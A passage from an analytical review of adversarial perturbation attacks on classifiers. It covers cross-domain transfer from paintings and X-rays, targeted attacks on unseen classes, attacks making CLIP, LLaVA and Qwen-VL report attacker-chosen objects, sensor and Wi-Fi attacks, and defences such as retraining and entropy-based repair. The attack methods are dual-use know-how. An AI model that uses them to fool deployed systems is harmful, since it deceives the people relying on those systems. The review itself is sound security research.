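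Overlap with ImageNet's classes doesn't predict which targets are vulnerable. CIFAR-10 and STL-10 share nine of their ten classes, yet accuracy fell by up to 41 points on one and by only 10 on the other. Something else must account for most of the difference, perhaps image size or the design of the target networks.

SVHN fits the idea that classes matter, since ImageNet has no digit classes and accuracy fell by only 6 to 8 points. But the digit images also differ from ImageNet photographs in many other ways. The bird, car and aircraft classifiers probably started as ImageNet networks and were then fine-tuned, as is usual for small datasets. If so, their features would resemble the substitute's even though their labels are much more specific.

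A perturbation can also carry over to a different kind of task. Wu and colleagues used 500 pictures from PASCAL VOC, a collection of everyday scenes, to make a perturbation for a VGG-16 classifier. They then applied it to Yolov3, a network that locates objects in a picture. Yolov3 made detection errors on 35 of 64 perturbed pictures, but it would have made some errors on the clean versions too, so it is uncertain how many the perturbation caused.

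### Paintings, comics and chest X-rays

In those attacks on other classes, the generator's training pictures and the substitute's both came from ImageNet or a similar collection. Naseer, Khan and colleagues (2019) varied the two separately in *Cross-Domain Transferability of Adversarial Perturbations*. They trained generators that take an image as input on about 80,000 paintings, 50,000 comics, 10,000 chest X-rays or ImageNet's own training set. The substitute was either an ImageNet classifier or ChexNet, a network trained to diagnose pneumonia from chest X-rays.

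Their loss compares the substitute's output for the perturbed picture with its output for the clean one, and rewards a large fall in the score of the original label. An ordinary cross-entropy loss uses only the output for the perturbed picture. For a generator trained on paintings with ResNet-152 as the substitute, switching from cross-entropy to this loss raised the fooling rate on VGG-16 from 79.2% to 87.0%. Most paintings have no correct ImageNet label, but the method doesn't need correct labels for the training pictures.

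Naseer and colleagues say in their abstract that generators trained on paintings, cartoons or medical images reach success rates as high as about 99%. This is true of some combinations, but the rate depends far more on the substitute than on the pictures. VGG-19 was a target in both sets of experiments, and these are its fooling rates with a budget of 10:

| Substitute | Generator's training pictures | Labels changed on VGG-19 |
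|---|---|---|
| ResNet-152 (ImageNet) | ImageNet | 93.3% |
| ResNet-152 (ImageNet) | comics | 88.8% |
| ResNet-152 (ImageNet) | paintings | 85.9% |
| ChexNet (X-rays) | comics | 48.5% |
| ChexNet (X-rays) | paintings | 47.1% |
| ChexNet (X-rays) | chest X-rays | 40.8% |
| none | random noise | 23.6% |

Replacing ImageNet's pictures with comics or paintings lowered the attacker's success rate by four to seven percentage points, and replacing the ImageNet classifier with ChexNet lowered it by about another 40. The paintings worked because the attacker computed gradients through a network that had learned from ImageNet. When VGG-16 was both the substitute and the target, comics and ImageNet's pictures each reached 99.8%.

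ChexNet's perturbations still did better than noise, though only slightly on some targets. With X-rays as training pictures, they changed 22.0% of ResNet-50's labels, compared with 18.1% for noise. ChexNet is a DenseNet-121, yet the ImageNet version of DenseNet-121 was the hardest of the three targets to fool, so sharing an architecture didn't make up for being trained on a different task.

Naseer and colleagues end their paper by reporting success rates of about 88% and 72% for an attacker who knows nothing about the target's data or labels. They measured these rates at the largest perturbation budget they tried, 32, where random noise alone changed 61.1% of VGG-19's predicted labels and 39.9% of DenseNet-121's.

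The comparison between ResNet-152 and ChexNet doesn't isolate the effect of knowing the classes, because ChexNet was also trained on a different kind of picture, with little of the texture that ImageNet classifiers rely on. A supplementary experiment by Naseer and colleagues comes closer. They split ImageNet into two halves of 500 classes each, trained VGG-16 and ResNet-50 from scratch on each half, and tested transfer to classes the attacker had not used. This removes every shared label but keeps the kind of picture the same. However, they show the results only in a graph, and use them to compare the two losses, not to measure how much shared labels help.

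### Choosing the wrong label

In a targeted attack, the attacker needs a way to represent the label they want, even if the substitute model doesn't have it. Inkawhich, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *Can Targeted Adversarial Examples Transfer*, studied substitute and target models with no labels in common. They first built a matrix of which substitute classes correspond to which target classes. To get a given label from the target, they then pushed the picture towards closely related classes in the substitute. For example, if the attacker wants the target to label a picture "ambulance" and the substitute has no such class, "minibus" might serve instead.

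Inkawhich and colleagues found that such attacks are possible and that the resulting perturbations are also good starting points for attacks that query the target. Unlike the untargeted attacks, this one requires the target's list of labels, because the attacker needs it to match the two sets of classes.

A generator may also have to handle target classes that were missing from its training. Sun, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *Any Target Can be Offense*, trained one that takes the image to be changed and the features of an example image from the target class. The training loss pulls the substitute model's features for the perturbed image towards those of the example. It also pulls the features of the perturbation alone towards those of the example, which is consistent with the idea that a perturbation works by containing features of a class.

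They trained the generator on 200 ImageNet classes, with 325 example pictures of each, and then asked it for the other 800. The substitute was ResNet-50 and the budget was 16. These are the shares of pictures that got exactly the chosen label:

| Target | 200 classes used in training | 800 other classes |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 (the substitute itself) | 96.6% | 41.7% |
| ResNet-152 | 83.4% | 23.1% |
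| VGG-19 | 82.2% | 26.0% |
| Inception-v3 | 34.3% | 5.9% |
| ViT (transformer) | 20.8% | 1.4% |

An older generator, which takes the number of the target label instead of an example picture, produced that label on 0.05% of pictures for the 800 other classes, even on ResNet-50. The number of an unfamiliar class contains no information about what the class looks like, so an example picture is much more useful than a class number for this kind of attack.

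Success on unfamiliar classes also depended on how many classes the generator had trained on. The success rate was low with 10 or 50 classes and reached 49.45% on ResNet-50 with 500. Sun and colleagues attribute the low rates to limited training data. Each class had 325 pictures, so the training set grew from 3,250 pictures for 10 classes to 162,500 for 500. As in the experiment by Jalwana and colleagues, it isn't clear how much of the gain came from the variety of classes and how much from the number of pictures.

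The choice of classes affected the attack's success rate even when the number of classes stayed the same. Sun and colleagues picked classes one at a time, each as different as possible from those already chosen. This raised the success rate on ResNet-152 by 16.5 points over a random choice, measured on the classes used in training.

The "unknown" classes were new only to the generator. ResNet-50 had already been trained on all 1,000 ImageNet classes, so its features separated the 800 that the generator had not been trained to imitate. An attacker whose substitute model had not been trained on a class might do much worse.

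### Models without a fixed list of labels

Some newer models have no built-in classes. CLIP, released by OpenAI in 2021, turns pictures and text into lists of numbers that it can compare. To use it as a classifier, the user writes a set of phrases, such as "a photo of a dog" and "a photo of a cat", and CLIP picks the one that best matches the picture. The user therefore chooses the classes and can change them at any time.

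This makes a fooling rate harder to interpret. Suppose a perturbation moves CLIP's features for a photo of a beagle closer to those of a basset hound. A user who asks CLIP to choose between 100 breeds will get the wrong answer, while one who asks it to choose between "dog" and "cat" will still get "dog". The effect on the features is the same in both cases, but an attacker who doesn't know the user's list of classes can't predict whether the label will change.

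Sun and colleagues also attacked CLIP, which has no fixed list of classes. Using ResNet-50 as the substitute, they made CLIP assign the chosen label to 20.1% of pictures for classes used in training and 4.4% for other classes. Both rates are close to those for Inception-v3 and ViT, so the lack of a fixed list didn't protect CLIP noticeably better than an unfamiliar architecture protects an ordinary classifier.

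They also attacked LLaVA and Qwen-VL, two models that give written answers to questions about pictures. They asked each model whether a given class was present and told it to begin with yes or no. For target classes outside the generator's training set, the models answered yes for the attacker's chosen class on 53% and 56% of perturbed pictures, compared with 7% to 8% of clean ones. The models failed to recognise the original class on only 23% to 34% of perturbed pictures.

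These rates are far above the 4.4% for CLIP, perhaps largely because yes-or-no questions are easier for the attacker. An attack on a classifier succeeds only if the chosen label scores higher than every other label. With yes-or-no questions, the model can answer yes for both the original object and the attacker's in the same picture.

For such models, "the same classes" can at most mean the categories that users are likely to ask about. An attacker can avoid guessing them by attacking the features directly, as in *Targeted Downstream-Agnostic Attack*. The attacker doesn't need a list of labels, but does need to know which encoder the victim uses or have one with similar features.

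## What the results imply for realistic attackers

The number of images an attacker needs depends on their other resources and their access to the target model. A hundred images can be enough for an attacker who has the target's parameters but far too few for one who has to train a substitute classifier on those images. To apply a published result to a real system, a reader first has to work out what access and resources the researchers gave their attacker.

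### Describing the attacker

Suya and colleagues ask researchers to state whether the attacker can query the target, what the target returns, how closely the attacker's data resemble the target's, and whether there are enough data to train a useful model. The possible answers combine into 24 settings. They found no published attacks for 12 of these, including all eight in which the attacker has plenty of data that match the target's only partly or not at all. They think this may be the most relevant case in practice, since almost anyone can collect roughly similar pictures from the internet, but few people can sample from a company's private training data.

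The grid may overstate this gap. Suya and colleagues count data as sufficient if the attacker can train a decent classifier or generator on it. Naseer and colleagues trained generators on about 80,000 paintings, yet the grid lists their attack under insufficient data.

Giving one attack more help than another can also distort comparisons between them. In the paper that introduced ODS-RGF, a query-based attack, ODS-RGF used four substitute classifiers and needed 1,242 queries on average, while the Square Attack used none and needed 2,317. Suya and colleagues then gave the Square Attack the same four substitutes. They first tried perturbations made against the substitutes and sent queries only for the pictures on which these failed. The Square Attack's average dropped to 117 queries.

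Recent papers tend to be precise about the attacker's access to parameters and queries. *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* (2026) lets its attacker see only the target's top label, not its scores, gradients or architecture. The threat model in *Defense That Attacks* is equally precise about access but doesn't specify the substitutes' training data. *Controllability-Aware Adversarial Examples Against LLM-Based Network Traffic Classifiers* (2026) does specify the data. Its attacker cannot query the target or see its design, but has the labelled training set and trains a substitute on the same part of it as the target.

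In three other recent studies, the attacker has less familiar kinds of help. *Low Rank Adaptation for Adversarial Perturbation* (Liu, Shi and colleagues, 2026) uses pictures unrelated to the target's task. *Dynamic Black-box Backdoor Attacks on IoT Sensory Data* (Chathoth and Lee, 2025) attacks classifiers that read motion sensors. *Zero-Knowledge Remote Adversarial Attack against Wi-Fi-based Human Activity Recognition* (Kim, Panchagatti and colleagues, 2026) disturbs the radio signals a device uses to infer what people are doing.

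The table starts with the attacker who has the most direct access to the target and ends with one who has almost nothing.

| What the attacker has | Experiments | Evidence from small datasets |
|---|---|---|
| The target's parameters, with few images or none | Hayes and Danezis; Huang and colleagues; data-free attacks; Chathoth and Lee | Strong for some networks: 10 to 100 images, or none |
| A ready-made classifier trained on the target's data, no queries | Dynamic maximin optimisation | Good: 500 images |
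| Queries and images from the target's domain | Papernot and colleagues; Mahmood and colleagues (adaptive); Wu and colleagues | Mixed: 32 to 500 images, with thousands of queries or more |
| Queries only | Zhou and colleagues; *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* | No training images needed |
| Queries, unrelated images and a classifier trained on other data | Liu and colleagues | Good: 1,000 images |
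| The target's training data or similar data, no queries or ready-made classifier | Li; the first-layer attack; Mahmood and colleagues (pure); *Controllability-Aware Adversarial Examples Against LLM-Based Network Traffic Classifiers*; Kim and colleagues | 20 to 1,000 images, but only with large perturbations |
| Unrelated images and a classifier trained on other data, no queries or label list | *Beyond ImageNet Attack*; Naseer and colleagues (with ChexNet) | None: at least 10,000 images |
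| No parameters, queries, classifier, training data or label list | One attack that alters the image's frequencies, listed by Suya and colleagues | No training images needed |

Small datasets have therefore been tested mainly for attackers who have another strong source of information about the target. None of these experiments used only a few hundred images for an attacker with unrelated data, an unrelated classifier and no queries.

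### Unrelated pictures from the internet

Liu and colleagues start from existing attacks that perturb one picture at a time. These attacks send the target many randomly altered copies of a picture and use the answers to estimate which direction leads to a wrong label. Most random directions are uninformative, so the search takes thousands of queries. Liu and colleagues try to restrict it to more promising directions:

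1. The attacker collects between 1,000 and 9,000 pictures, which need not resemble the target's training data.
2. The attacker computes gradients for these pictures on a downloaded classifier.
3. An attribution method, which estimates how much each part of a picture affects the classifier's decision, marks the parts of each gradient that matter most.
4. The attacker trains an auto-encoder to compress the gradients into short codes and rebuild them.
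5. During the attack, the attacker draws random codes and lets the decoder turn them into full-size directions to test on the target.

One target was a ResNet-50 trained from scratch to recognise 200 bird species, with no ImageNet pretraining. The ordinary version of the attack needed a median L2 change of 1.81, with pixel values from 0 to 1. Guiding the search with 9,000 ImageNet pictures reduced the median to 0.58, and guiding it with pictures of celebrities' faces reduced it to 0.75. With 1,000 ImageNet pictures the median was 0.72, so the attack was only slightly less effective with a ninth of the data.

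In a separate test on a bird classifier initialized with ImageNet weights, the ordinary attack needed about 10,000 queries to reduce accuracy to 66%, while the guided attack needed fewer than 1,000.

The benefit varied a good deal. On a classifier of car models, the median change fell only from 3.84 to 3.40. Each median comes from just 100 test pictures, which may be why 3,000 auxiliary pictures did slightly worse than 1,000.

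Liu and colleagues also offer a proof that perturbations lie in a small subspace. If a classifier is approximately linear near a picture, the smallest perturbation that changes its label is a combination of the gradients of the class scores, so 200 classes allow at most 200 independent directions. But those directions can differ from picture to picture, and the proof doesn't explain why gradients from faces should help with birds. The experiment is much better evidence that different classifiers share useful directions.

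### Easier than assumed, or helped more than it seems

These results support the view that attacks are easier than people assume, because an attacker doesn't need a dataset comparable to the one used to train the target. Someone who downloads a similar classifier can make a fairly strong perturbation from 500 pictures, and someone who can query the target can benefit from a thousand pictures of a different subject. The downloaded classifier was trained on far more pictures, but the attacker gets it for free, so relying on it doesn't reduce the threat for everyday photographs.

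On the other hand, published attacks may look stronger than they would be outside the laboratory. In a survey of 18 transfer attacks, every substitute model shared labels with its target. In the traffic study, the attacker also has the target's own training partition and knows which features the classifier uses. That is reasonable if the target was trained on a public benchmark, but a network operator would probably train on its own traffic, which outsiders can't download. Suya and colleagues report that removing the overlap between the attacker's and the target's training data can weaken attacks significantly.

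Easy test conditions can also lead researchers to overestimate attackers. When Suya and colleagues halved the perturbation budget from 16 to 8, the success rates of some attacks on a standard classifier fell from nearly 100% to below 60%. But researchers can underestimate attackers if they stop an attack too early. One targeted attack's success rate rose from under 20% to nearly 80% when it ran longer.

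The right view for a given system depends largely on whether a similar classifier is publicly available. Public classifiers usually exist for photographs of animals, vehicles and household objects. Suya and colleagues caution that image classification isn't a security-critical application, and that there is little evidence on how well findings about images carry over to areas such as malware detection. Sensor and radio data are a useful check because an attacker is less likely to find a suitable classifier to download.

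### Sensor recordings that the classifier never saw

Chathoth and Lee attacked three classifiers that read accelerometers and gyroscopes. Two recognise six activities, such as walking and sitting, from the MotionSense and UCI datasets. The third compares two recordings of a person's gait and decides whether they come from the same person. The generator takes in a recording and outputs a perturbation δ. It learns by minimising

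L = cross-entropy(chosen label, predicted label) + λ‖δ‖²

where λ controls how strongly training penalises large changes.

Chathoth and Lee call δ a backdoor trigger, but that term normally refers to attacks in which someone tampers with the classifier's training so that it responds to a particular pattern, for instance by letting in anyone who wears a certain pair of glasses. An evasion attack exploits weaknesses that an unmodified classifier already has. They don't modify the classifier, so their method works like the generators that take an image as input.

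Their use of "black-box" is also questionable. They say the attacker sees only the classifier's predictions, but their algorithm trains the generator by backpropagating a loss computed from those predictions. This requires either the classifier's parameters or a method for estimating gradients from queries, and they don't describe such a method. The results are best read as evidence about an attacker with white-box access.

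To test whether the attacker needs the classifier's own training data, they divided each dataset into three separate parts. A fixed 20% was for testing, and the generator and the classifier shared the remaining 80%. The table gives success rates, with the average change to a sensor reading in brackets:

| Generator's share | Classifier's share | Gait | MotionSense | UCI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 10% | 81% (0.39) | 98% (0.53) | 98% (0.56) |
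| 50% | 30% | 74% (0.47) | 98% (0.61) | 98% (0.61) |
| 30% | 50% | 64% (0.50) | 97% (0.67) | 97% (0.66) |
| 10% | 70% | 54% (0.52) | 95% (0.77) | 96% (0.74) |

For the two activity classifiers, success hardly depends on how much data the attacker has. The 10% share is about 1,000 recordings for UCI and 14,000 for MotionSense. For gait, about 7,400 samples gave a success rate of only 54%. Chathoth and Lee attribute the difference to how much people's walking varies, which seems plausible.

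The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the attacker's data, though. The classifier's share of the data grew each time the generator's shrank, so the attacker with the least data also faced the best-trained classifier. The perturbation size also varied. The average change was 0.08 for MotionSense and 0.09 for UCI when the generator trained on 70% of the classifier's training data, and at least six times as large when it trained on separate data. Random noise with an average change of 0.5 already had a 67% success rate on UCI, so the generator's 96% with an average change of 0.74 is less impressive than it looks.

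In another test, the generator trained on part of the classifier's own data. Chathoth and Lee report that 2% of that data was enough for the two activity classifiers (roughly 150 recordings for UCI), but the gait classifier again needed more.

### Gathering Wi-Fi signals

Kim and colleagues study an attacker who has to record data. Wi-Fi signals change as people move around a room, and a device can use these changes to recognise activities without anyone's consent. The attacker here is trying to protect people's privacy. A router slightly alters the known signal it sends at the start of each packet, so that the device misjudges how the room affects the signal it receives.

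The method is called "zero-knowledge" because the router has no information about the target's architecture, its sampling rate or the stretch of time it analyses. The router still needs a substitute classifier, which it trains on labelled recordings of the activities the target is meant to recognise. It uses whole recordings to compute perturbations against this substitute. A generator then learns to imitate these perturbations from only the five most recent measurements, since in real use the rest of the movement hasn't happened yet.

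For one of their three datasets, Kim and colleagues collected 1,440 samples of five activities from six volunteers over three days. Collecting that many samples is a modest amount of work, but it requires people, equipment and knowledge of the relevant activities. The method reduced the accuracy of every classifier they tested to the level of random guessing, including types that differed from the substitute model. They didn't vary the number of samples, so it is unclear whether a few dozen would have been enough.

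The attack also seems able to handle a change of surroundings, which would worry an attacker more than a change of architecture. In one test, the substitute learned from recordings made behind an obstruction, while the target operated with a clear line of sight. The attack removed 75% of the target's accuracy with a perturbation about half as strong as a simpler imitation method needed.

The perturbations are large by the standards of image attacks. In a live test, the router used a perturbation of −4 dB relative to the signal it altered, or about 60% of the signal's amplitude under the usual convention. This cut the target's accuracy by more than half, while 99.7% of data packets still arrived. People can't see radio signals, so the practical limit is how much the change disrupts communication. The attacker also has to control the signal, and ordinary Wi-Fi chips don't allow this kind of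 alteration. Kim and colleagues used software-defined radios.

### Keeping data, weights and answers private

Keeping the training set secret helps most when the attacker has to build a substitute model and can't find similar data elsewhere. On CIFAR-10, for instance, the query-based attack of Mahmood and colleagues was far weaker with 1% of the training data than with all of it. A company that trains on its own sensor or network data may get real protection from keeping that data secret.

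Secrecy helps much less if the company publishes the model's weights, because an attacker can use them to compute a strong perturbation with few or no pictures. It also helps less when public classifiers cover similar subjects. Training from scratch on private data doesn't fully protect a model either, as shown by the bird classifier that was attacked with the help of celebrity faces. Hiding the list of labels mainly hinders targeted attacks.

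Withholding a model's weights removes the attacker's most direct source of gradients, and perturbations made on a substitute model usually work less well. But withholding the weights doesn't by itself limit queries. Suya and colleagues describe a model that runs on the attacker's own hardware inside a secure enclave, a protected part of the processor that keeps the parameters encrypted. The attacker can't read the parameters but can query the model without limit.

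An attacker's success also depends on what the target returns. Suya and colleagues report that the best attack using only labels succeeded about 20% of the time within 10,000 queries, while attacks that used the score for every class almost always succeeded. Returning only the top label therefore makes attacks harder, but it also withholds the scores from legitimate users who want them.

A query cap has to be low to work against a well-prepared attacker. A limit of 1,000 queries per picture would stop many attacks that start from scratch, but the Square Attack with four substitutes needed 117 queries on average. No cap affects an attacker who makes the perturbation entirely on a substitute and sends only the finished picture. An attacker who uses queries to find a universal perturbation can also spread those queries over every picture they later change.

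### Retraining the classifier

A defender can also try to remove the weakness itself. Hayes and Danezis tested this over 20 rounds on a VGG-19 trained on CIFAR-10. In each round, they trained a new generator against the current classifier, then retrained the classifier on both clean pictures and pictures perturbed by that generator.

After every retraining, the classifier labelled nearly all of the perturbed pictures correctly, but the next generator produced new perturbations that worked. Attack success fell by 25% between the first round and the last, and then neither the classifier nor the generator improved further. Hayes and Danezis don't say whether the 25% is relative or in percentage points.

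The attacker in this game could read the new parameters after every round. An attacker without that access would have only a perturbation that no longer worked, so regular retraining might be more useful if the weights were also kept secret. Hayes and Danezis didn't test whether a perturbation made on another network would still transfer to the retrained one.

Chathoth and Lee tested a single round of defense and renewed attack on the gait classifier. Retraining restored the classifier's accuracy on perturbed recordings to 94%, but a new generator succeeded 87% of the time, compared with 91% originally.

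A newer defence avoids making universal perturbations altogether. Sun, Sun and Zhao (2025), in *Democratic Training Against Universal Adversarial Perturbations*, measured how evenly activity is spread across the units of a layer. They turn the layer's outputs into shares p₁, p₂ and so on that add up to 1, and compute the entropy

H = −Σ pₖ log pₖ

which is high when many units contribute and low when a few dominate. In the deeper layers of the networks they studied, targeted universal perturbations made the entropy unusually low. This fits the idea that a universal perturbation contains a strong feature that drowns out the picture.

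The defender takes clean pictures, alters each one in small steps to lower the entropy of a deep layer, and fine-tunes the network to label both versions correctly. This should teach the network not to rely on a few dominant features. The defender doesn't need to know which label an attacker might choose.

Sun and colleagues tested the repair on seven networks. It cut the average success rate of targeted perturbations from 79.4% to 2.8%, lowered accuracy on clean pictures by about two percentage points, and took 19 minutes on average. It also cut the success rate of perturbations made by Poursaeed and colleagues' generator from 63.2% to 2.5%.

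The method needs clean pictures equal to at most 5% of the training set, or up to 2,500 for CIFAR-10 and 64,000 for ImageNet. That is far more than some white-box attacks need. The requirement is no obstacle for the company that trained the model, but it matters more to people who have downloaded a classifier and want to repair it. Sun and colleagues designed the method for these users, but don't show how well it works with only a few hundred pictures.

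An attacker who can read the repaired network succeeds more often than the headline figure suggests. When Sun and colleagues made new targeted perturbations against six repaired networks, the success rate averaged 23.6% and reached 40.9% on one network. Both rates are still far below the original ones.

Untargeted attacks, which most of the experiments with small datasets use, are harder to stop. Perturbations made before the repair still changed 30% of labels after it, down from 91%, and on VGG-19 they changed 56%. Sun and colleagues found no clear drop in entropy for untargeted perturbations on VGG-19, which probably explains why the repair worked less well there. They don't report how well new untargeted perturbations work against the repaired networks.
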